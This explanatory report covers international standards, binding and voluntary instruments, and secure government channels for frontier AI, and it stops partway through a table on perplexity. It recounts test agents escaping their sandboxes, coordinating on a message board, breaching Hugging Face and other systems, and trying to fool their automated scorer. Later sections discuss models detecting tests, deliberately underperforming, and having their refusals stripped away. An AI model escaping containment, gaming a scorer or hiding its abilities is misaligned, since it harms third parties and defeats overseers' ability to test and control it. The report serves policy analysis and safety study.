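# International standards and secure government channels for frontier AI

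## What do a standards regime and a secure channel for frontier AI mean?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They write software, answer scientific questions and, when a developer sets them up as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most of the companies that build them are in the United States or China, but people almost anywhere use them and can be harmed when they fail. Two proposals respond to this gap between where the models are built and where their effects are felt. An international standards regime would give states shared rules for frontier AI and arrangements for setting, checking and enforcing them. A secure channel would give governments a protected line for warning each other of incidents, which are events where an AI system causes or nearly causes serious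 harm, or acts outside its authorised limits.

A definition that changes with the technology gives regulators little help in deciding whether a rule covers a particular model. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting a catastrophic cyber-attack and evading human control. They chose the word "could" because developers have to take many precautions before anyone knows what a model can do. They admit that the definition is too loose for regulation. As a first marker they suggest compute, the processing power used in training, but they note that better data and algorithms can also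 produce a leading model.

### One requirement in four forms

A technical standard, a national law, a voluntary commitment and a treaty can all contain the same requirement, which is one reason people confuse them. One example is the requirement that a developer test a model for cyber-attack ability before releasing it. This table uses invented wordings of that requirement to show how the four differ.

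| Form | How the cyber test might read | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Run the model as an agent on a fixed set of hacking tasks, in an isolated network, with its safeguards off. Record the share of tasks it solves and any attempt to leave the network. | Nobody, until a law, contract or agreement makes it binding |
| National law | A developer must test each frontier model by a recognised method before release and send the results to the regulator, or pay a fine. | Developers within that state's reach |
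| Voluntary commitment | We will test our models for cyber-attack ability before release and let qualified outsiders examine them. | The signatories, through their reputation only |
| Treaty | Each party shall ensure that developers under its jurisdiction carry out the test. | States that join |

The standard is the most detailed of these texts, but it is not binding on its own. It has to specify which tasks the agent attempts, how long it may try and who scores the result, because laboratories that make these choices differently will produce figures that can't be compared. As Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out, only governments can decide who must follow a standard, who inspects and what the penalty is for failure.

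Biometric Update cites a comparison by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, who finds that California law and the EU's AI Act impose binding duties on developers, while the US federal process is voluntary. President Trump ordered that process in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which binds the agencies that must set it up but does not require any developer to take part. Agencies must build a classified benchmark of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump also specified that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

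The Paris Call for AI safety and security, of 9 November 2026, is a voluntary commitment by states and companies. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, along with executives of ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to the Canadian announcement relayed in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). Developers promised to report known capabilities and risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways of shutting them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The evaluations cover cyber-attack ability, among other subjects. The Dutch government classifies the text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as a diplomatic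 statement. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth, in the words of Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). That is a fair description of any voluntary commitment, and it is also why companies and states that would not yet accept a law can sign one.

In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a treaty, asking the UN General Assembly to consider a Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Biometric Update notes that such a convention would still have to settle whether one country would accept an evaluation carried out in another, and whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers. A treaty binds states, so its version of the cyber test would normally apply to a developer only through national law, and that law would need a standard to define what counts as a test. A working regime would probably need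 all of these texts at once, except perhaps the voluntary one.

### The four jobs of a regime

Whatever form states choose, somebody has to write the standards, check compliance, enforce the rules and share information. For the cyber test, writing the standards means choosing the hacking tasks and setting the capability threshold, the score at which a developer must have specified safeguards in place. Someone other than the developer checks compliance by rerunning the test or reading the logs. A regulator enforces the rules by fining a developer that skipped the test or keeping its model off the market. Sharing information means telling regulators in other countries about a dangerous result before the model is available there.

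These jobs need different skills and different amounts of trust, and one organisation need not do them all. Balakrishnan pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, for technical standards, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, for verification. Letting a rival state's inspectors into a laboratory requires much more trust than agreeing on a test method with its engineers.

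The idea of an international body for this work took shape in 2023, when *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues) sketched an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents were the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets air travel standards that states apply; the IAEA; and the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews how well countries fight money laundering. Ho and colleagues thought the main obstacles were that AI might change faster than a committee can write standards and that states might see no reason to join. They also expected monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very hard. The organization had still not been created in September 2026, when twenty-two leaders, none of them from the United States or China, called on UN members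 to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification.

Several kinds of actor already do parts of the work:

- Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI build the models, test them first and know the most about them.
- AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and develop test methods. The UK has its AI Security Institute; the US counterpart, CAISI, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.
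- Standards organisations turn general principles into technical requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the best known, and the ITU group that writes security standards went from eight work items on AI agents to 25 in a year.
- Governments make and enforce law, sign treaties and would run any secure channel.
- UN bodies give states a place to negotiate and, through the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a shared reading of the evidence.

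### Why a secure channel is a separate proposal

A secure channel is an agreed line of communication, with named contacts and procedures, that governments use to notify each other of incidents. It is secure if each side can be sure who is at the other end, outsiders cannot read or forge the messages, and the receiving government protects what it learns.

A channel covers part of the fourth job, sharing information, and doesn't depend on the other three. Two governments can disagree about which tests a developer should run, whether to license models and who should inspect them, and one can still tell the other that an AI agent has got loose in its hospital network. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel of this kind, though they are not expected to agree on common rules soon. Diplomats call such a step a confidence-building measure. It lowers the risk that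 a rival mistakes an accident for an attack, without restricting what either side builds.

A secure channel can work without shared safety standards, but it does need rules for reporting incidents. A government can pass on only what it knows, and companies hold most of the early evidence of an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

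### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, the case for both proposals rested largely on forecasts of what AI systems might do.

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was behind most of what followed. OpenAI ran the agents without the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure their full ability. It relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents away from the internet and each other.

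OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 8 July agents escaped their sandboxes by using a flaw in an internal software service to reach the internet, and that they turned the same service into a message board. Two days later an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. According to the technical report that OpenAI published alongside this summary on 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 server workers, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

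Besides Hugging Face, agents broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and went public on 21 July. It had missed earlier signs, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

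OpenAI investigated with the help of outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Hugging Face wrote its own account, and Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on it, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI independently investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

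The two August reports differ on motive. OpenAI stressed cheating, saying the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. But OpenAI also described agents reasoning about the scorer, and both reports attribute much of the trouble to tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. A standard for cyber testing would therefore have to cover the quality of the tasks and the strength of the sandbox as well as the score.

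METR had no right of entry, so its access depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, which left out the later attack on its own infrastructure, and could redact non-public information. METR stated that it had mentioned every important redaction. It took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also acknowledged that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

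OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and the UN's scientific panel treated it as a warning of one way humans could lose control of AI. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on a government health statistics portal. His confirmation made it harder to see such events as a matter between American companies. A later review found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data.

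The July breach also exposes a weakness in the requirement to test before release. The harm began during OpenAI's own testing, and the model responsible was never due for release, so a rule that takes effect only at release would not have covered it. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that oversight must begin during development, and the breach is good evidence for that view. Even with a secure channel, the US government could not have told anyone before 20 July, a week after the main attack ended, that an American company's agents were behind the intrusion, because OpenAI itself did not know.

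## What international rules and bodies exist at the end of 2026?

As of early December 2026, no treaty requires developers to test frontier models, report incidents or admit inspectors. Governments have signed declarations, set up expert bodies and invited companies to publish reports. The clearest penalties for foreign developers come from a regional law, the EU's AI Act. The United States and China seldom sign the same text, and the texts both have signed commit them to little.

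### The summit pledges of 2023 and 2024

Most of today's arrangements go back to two summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU. According to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation*, they agreed that AI should be made and used safely, promised policies on transparency and testing, and planned a scientific network. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, governments backed the creation of AI safety institutes and networks between them in a declaration published by the UK government. Companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, which cover safety assessments, capability thresholds and release decisions.

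Governments have kept the pledges on science and on institutes. An international group of experts publishes the *International AI Safety Report*, which has a 2026 edition, and the institutes have a working network. Governments have kept the pledges on transparency and testing less consistently. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) found settled arrangements for disclosure and transparency reporting in 10 of the 24 countries they assessed. Under 40% of the countries had settled arrangements for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These 24 countries are not the same group as the Bletchley signatories, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well the signatories have kept their pledges.

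It is harder to judge whether companies have kept their pledges. Many developers now publish safety frameworks, but the Seoul commitments did not assign an outside body to check whether each company follows its framework. OpenAI signed the commitments two years before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The summits have continued, with wider attendance but less substantive declarations. In New Delhi in February 2026, dozens of nations, again including the United States and China, called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public.

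### The Paris Call

In November, President Macron of France sought agreement among a smaller group on a more specific text. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists four civil society groups alongside the six states and ten companies that signed first, and describes the text as open to others. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

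The published lists of signatories differ. A day later, Government.nl listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. Stanciuc still counted six countries that evening. The three extra states may have signed late, but ABC Color's summary of the French communiqué says they also attended the meeting, so the Dutch list may include participants that didn't sign. The wording of the call also varies, with Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version naming verification among the matters needing immediate results, while the Canadian version omits the word.

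The signatories made three sets of promises. In the set on evaluation, they promised to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. They also promised to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. It is still undecided who would write the standards, and companies are planning their own standards body.

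The second set concerns responsibility. The developers' promise to build in ways of shutting models down also applies during training and internal use, so it covers the stage at which the July breach began. Developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's trained refusals. This danger matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Governments recognised a need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

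The third heading covers early warning and incident reporting. The signatories were more cautious here. They saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing information about serious ones, and they undertook to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments did commit to secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, but these are for employees and others with concerns about a company, not for communication between governments.

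Many of the commitments are qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which leaves a company considerable room to decline. The strongest sentence commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only those that competent national authorities have set or recognised, so it requires nothing in a country without such standards. The text also contains no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc notes, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about releasing equally dangerous models and both claim to have met their commitments.

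The French communiqué set no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to raise the subject at the G20 when Britain chairs it in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. These positions suggest that countries may agree on comparable tests before they agree on common rules.

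The United States has no general objection to signing AI agreements with allies. Six days after the Paris meeting, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including Japan, India, the UK and the United Arab Emirates. According to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), the declaration aims to protect the technology, energy and logistics that advanced AI depends on. It sets up working groups on supply chains, innovation policy, AI adoption and security, but does not cover how developers should test their models.

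### The United Nations bodies

The UN has the widest membership, and its work on AI so far consists of assessment and debate. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, which has 40 experts from all regions. The panel assesses evidence for governments but cannot demand documents from companies or prescribe policy.

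The panel issued its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven fields that range from the science of AI to human rights and security. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the central difficulty is that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The panel tried to work faster with its September brief on the Hugging Face breach, publishing an unedited version two months after the event so that leaders gathering in New York could read it.

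In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that had combined in the breach: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The experts gave two interpretations of the evidence. The milder one is that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, since one company's failure can spread across borders. That is a case for international rules, although drafting them is outside the panel's mandate.

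States discuss such findings at the Global Dialogue, and attending does not commit them to anything. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July, a few days after the panel reported, and the resolution provides for another meeting in New York in 2027.

The General Assembly has split when it has moved from discussing AI to drafting texts on it. In November its Second Committee, which handles economic questions, adopted a resolution on AI that Russia had drafted with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) gives the vote as 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 193 members supported it. The text calls for wider access to AI for developing countries, warns against a monopoly by a few firms and states, and excludes military uses. According to Russia's deputy representative, Western states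 objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology. The full Assembly is due to vote in December, but the resolution will not be binding even if it is adopted.

The US and China disagree about whether the UN should have a larger role. At the Security Council in September, the US representative rejected global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation, and suggested that the opposing view would help certain major powers keep a monopoly. The two governments also have a bilateral dialogue on AI.

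China has also backed a body outside the UN. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include beneficial, safe and fair AI development, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Unlike the Western-led arrangements, it is an intergovernmental organisation with founding members, but a founding agreement falls far short of a tested set of safety rules.

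On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him asking states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that he did not want one model for every country, but asked for common terms, comparable assessments and shared lessons from serious incidents. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary meeting for 15 December, where states will hold discussions but not adopt resolutions.

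### The institutes' network and the G7 framework

Smaller groups have done more of the technical work. Government testing bodies cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, known until recently as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

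The network's new name leaves out "safety" and describes what the members can agree to do together. They ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents in July 2025 and published their points of agreement on automated evaluations in February 2026. The US standards agency, NIST, announced that publication, so the United States takes part in the network while staying out of the Paris Call. The Paris signatories named the network as a way to make evaluation results comparable. Technical cooperation between the United States and the Paris group can therefore continue without a shared political text. However, the network has no authority over developers, and members face no penalty for ignoring its methods.

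The G7 countries rely on voluntary disclosure by companies. Their Hiroshima AI Process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and a reporting framework followed in 2025. Companies that choose to report answer a common set of questions about how they identify, test for and reduce risks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers. CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety* reports that ministers reaffirmed their support in 2026 and presented the framework as a way to coordinate risk assessment internationally. Readers can compare companies' descriptions of their testing, but the framework gives nobody a right to examine the tests themselves.

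### Binding law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first international convention on AI in May 2024. The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States outside Europe can join. The United States, the UK and the EU signed in September 2024. Canada signed in February 2025, following 12 other early signatories, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Canada signs Council of Europe AI convention to address global risks*.

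A state must ratify the convention, not just sign it, to take on these duties, and the convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. States must apply the duties to public authorities but have some choice about how to deal with private companies, and they may exempt activities that protect national security. A conference of the parties reviews how states carry out the convention but cannot fine them or their companies. The convention sets no capability thresholds and requires no tests of frontier models, so it would do little about a breach like the one in July.

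The EU's AI Act binds companies directly. It applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou that sells access to customers in the EU has the same duties as one in Paris, and must also appoint a representative in the EU. The EU doesn't need a treaty with the United States or China to do this, because it is regulating access to its own market.

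Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, including by adversarial methods, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

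Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through the provider's interface or the model's source code, either itself or by appointing independent experts. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, and to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing it access for an evaluation.

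These powers also have effects outside Europe. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so its tests for European regulators also cover the model that Americans and Brazilians will use. But the law depends on the developer wanting to sell in Europe. A company can delay or cancel a release there, and the Commission's orders to withdraw a model do not remove it from other markets. The Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research, as well as military and national security uses. OpenAI's internal research model, which it never meant to release, might have fallen outside the Act, even though its agents attacked a company with many European users.

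On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Google and Meta signed it but stayed out of the Paris Call six weeks later. An auditor hired by a company may well find problems that the Commission would miss, since the auditor can be in the building every week. But a company that disagrees with a finding can ignore the auditor under the accord with some damage to its reputation, whereas in Europe it may lose access to the market.

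### How prepared are national governments?

All these instruments rely on national authorities to do the testing and receive the reports. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, published an assessment of whether those authorities are ready, led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. It covers 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones. Using public information up to 31 August 2026, it rates each country by tier on 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. The top two tiers stand for "relatively stable arrangements".

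The percentages below are the share of all the marks in a dimension that fell in those two tiers.

| Dimension | Marks in the top two tiers | Least widespread arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and capacity to implement policy (7 of 24 countries) |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border notification and joint exercises (7) |
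| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting of incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Limits on what deployed systems may do (5) |
| Accountability, including for agents and open models | 27% | Data, supply chain and open-source governance (5) |

Countries did best at activities that involve committees and documents. Sixteen of the 24 had stable arrangements for setting standards, and 14 for taking part in international mechanisms. Only six had them for incident reporting, which is a problem for any secure channel that depends on such reports. High-income countries scored higher overall than the other two income groups. Those two scored about the same, but the poorest group included only three countries, so that comparison is weak evidence.

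The method probably makes governments look better than they are, because it's easier to find a published procedure than to find out whether anyone follows it. More than 40% of the countries had stable arrangements for independent verification, which is surprisingly high given that the best-known investigation of 2026 depended on a company's goodwill. But the method also misses some of what governments do, since public documents contain little about classified work such as the cyber benchmark that Trump ordered, and the cut-off date excludes everything from the White House accord to the Paris Call.

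The writing group came from Chinese institutions, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the contributors included Chinese AI companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the other co-lead, works at the University of Cambridge. The writers caution against using the results to rank countries. The broad finding that institutions are more developed than working procedures is more believable than any single score. A bias towards documents would tend to hide weak procedures, but the assessment still found many.

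### The main instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is in it | What it requires | Does it bind? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Six states and ten companies at launch; a later Dutch list has nine of each | Common evaluation framework, disclosure of risks, ability to shut models down, incident sharing | No | Criticism |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, whom the General Assembly mandated | Assessments of the evidence | No duties for states or companies | Does not apply |
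| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN members | Discussion | No | Does not apply |
| Institutes' network | Government testing bodies; ten founding members, without China | Cooperation on test methods and joint tests | No | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention | European and other signatories, including Canada and the US | Use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Review by the other parties, no fines |
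| G7 reporting framework | Companies that choose to report | Public answers to common questions about risk management | No | Nothing beyond loss of reputation |
| EU AI Act | Any provider of general-purpose models on the EU market | Documentation; for the most capable models, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Yes | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal from the EU market |
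| White House accord | The US president and six US companies | Internal controls and outside auditors | No | Loss of reputation |

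## What would the standards require, and who would write them?

The Paris signatories promised shared technical standards for testing frontier models, but they have not yet agreed on what those standards would contain. If a standard said only that "developers shall test their models for dangerous abilities", someone would still have to decide which models it covers, how to run the tests, which results require action and what the developer must then do.

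### The parts of a frontier standard

The following standard for cyber-attack ability is an invention, numbers included, but it has the six parts that a working one would need.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The standard applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to any other model that solves 10 of the 50 tasks in a short screening test. |
| Test method | Run the model as an agent on 100 unpublished hacking tasks in an isolated network, with its safeguards off. Allow ten attempts at each task. |
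| Pass mark | A model that solves 20 or more tasks is "high-risk". |
| Required safeguards | Nobody may run a high-risk model, even inside the company, without live monitoring and a way to stop it. Before release, outside testers must spend 500 hours trying to get round its refusals and find no general method. |
| Protection of model weights | The weights of a high-risk model stay on systems that can withstand organised criminals and dishonest employees. |
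| Incident reporting | The developer reports any escape from a test environment to the regulator within 72 hours. |

Compute makes a convenient trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. The screening test would catch some of those models, but only after someone has trained and run them. Drafters also have to decide how to treat adapted models, since a second company can add a good deal of hacking skill to an existing model with a tiny fraction of the original compute.

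The number of attempts a test method allows can decide the result. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, with ten attempts, and over 99% with fifty. To set the number, drafters must choose which attacker they have in mind. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target's software may get fifty attempts, while one who sets off an alarm with each failure may get only one.

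Under this standard, a developer whose model scores high must apply the safeguards, but the score is imprecise. On a test of 100 tasks, a result of 20 has a margin of error of about eight tasks either way, so a model that solves 17 may be as dangerous as one that solves 23. A cautious drafter could lower the threshold to allow for this, but some harmless models would then need the safeguards too.

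Testers can't derive the threshold from statistics, because nobody has a formula for converting the number of tasks a model solves into real-world harm, such as disabled hospitals. Companies therefore define their own thresholds largely in words. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025, for instance, rates a model "High" for cyber risk if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Two competent testers could read the same logs and disagree about whether a target was reasonably well defended.

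The example covers internal use because of the July breach. For models on sale, the 500 hours of outside testing mean little without a rule about who the testers are, since an expert may find flaws in an afternoon that a novice would miss after a month of testing. Strict refusals can also leave defenders worse off, because a security team checking its own network asks a model for much the same help as a criminal does and may be refused too.

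Refusals and monitoring no longer protect anyone once a model's weights are stolen, so drafters have to decide which attackers developers must be able to keep out. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) set out five levels of security in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, from protection against amateurs to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They thought the highest level would take years to reach. Anthropic tightened its own rules in May 2025, mainly to protect against sophisticated attackers outside government. Protection against theft serves no purpose if a developer publishes its weights, so the standard would have to either forbid publication above the pass mark or accept that its requirements on theft don't apply to those developers.

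The hard choice in incident reporting is when the time limit should start. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so a 72-hour limit starting from that discovery would have expired on 23 July, two days after the company disclosed the incident publicly. If the limit had started with the monitoring alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 30 June, eight days before the agents escaped. Regulators might then have prevented the breach, but under that rule they would also receive a report for every false alarm. Existing rules also differ in how long they allow. California generally allows 15 days from discovery, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

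### Why test results are hard to trust

Even a carefully drafted test measures more than the model. An agent needs a harness, the software that feeds it information, gives it tools and manages what it remembers, and a better harness can raise the score a lot. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports the model's scores on a set of interactive puzzles, similar to video games, whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness that the foundation uses for every company, and 99.9% on a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. If a standard had set a threshold of 80%, the same model would have been below it with the first harness and above it with the second.

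ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare models like for like, which is sensible for ranking them. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model is needs something closer to the higher score, since attackers will build the best harness they can. A cyber standard therefore probably needs two runs, one on a common harness for comparison and one by a skilled team trying to get the most out of the model. Testers who stop the second run after a week do not know what they would have found in another week, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

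Tests also become less useful over time. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, and Astra's results followed within six months. Once every leading model scores near 100%, a test no longer measures the differences between them. Its tasks may also leak into training data, which would let a model score well by remembering answers. A standard that listed its hacking tasks in an annex might be out of date before the committee published it. It would be better to specify how to replace the tasks and who keeps them secret. New tasks also need checking, since some may be impossible, as some were in ExploitGym.

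A further difficulty is that models may recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Much stronger models have appeared since. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become still more aware of when developers are evaluating or training them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

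In the cyber example, a model that behaves well only under examination could pass a check on whether it stays inside its authorised limits, then exceed them in use. A model could also stay under the pass mark by solving fewer hacking tasks than it can. Testers can hide a test inside ordinary work, or read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected the test. Reading the reasoning works only while it is a fair record of what drives the model's behaviour.

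### Perplexity and the proposal for common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that avoids some of these difficulties because it does not use tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He starts from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast amount of text and code. He regards the methods that developers apply afterwards as mostly ways of using what the model learned in pretraining. On this view, a single number for the quality of pretraining would be the best guide to how AI is advancing.

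To measure perplexity, a tester takes a text that the model has not seen and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the text has N tokens and those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ]

If a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the average of the negative logarithms is 1.04, and exp(1.04) is about 2.83. The model's average uncertainty was therefore the same as in a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this score, which would be 1.04 in this example and zero for the perfect model.

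OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code that it held out of training, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. The second column of the table below converts the published figures on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
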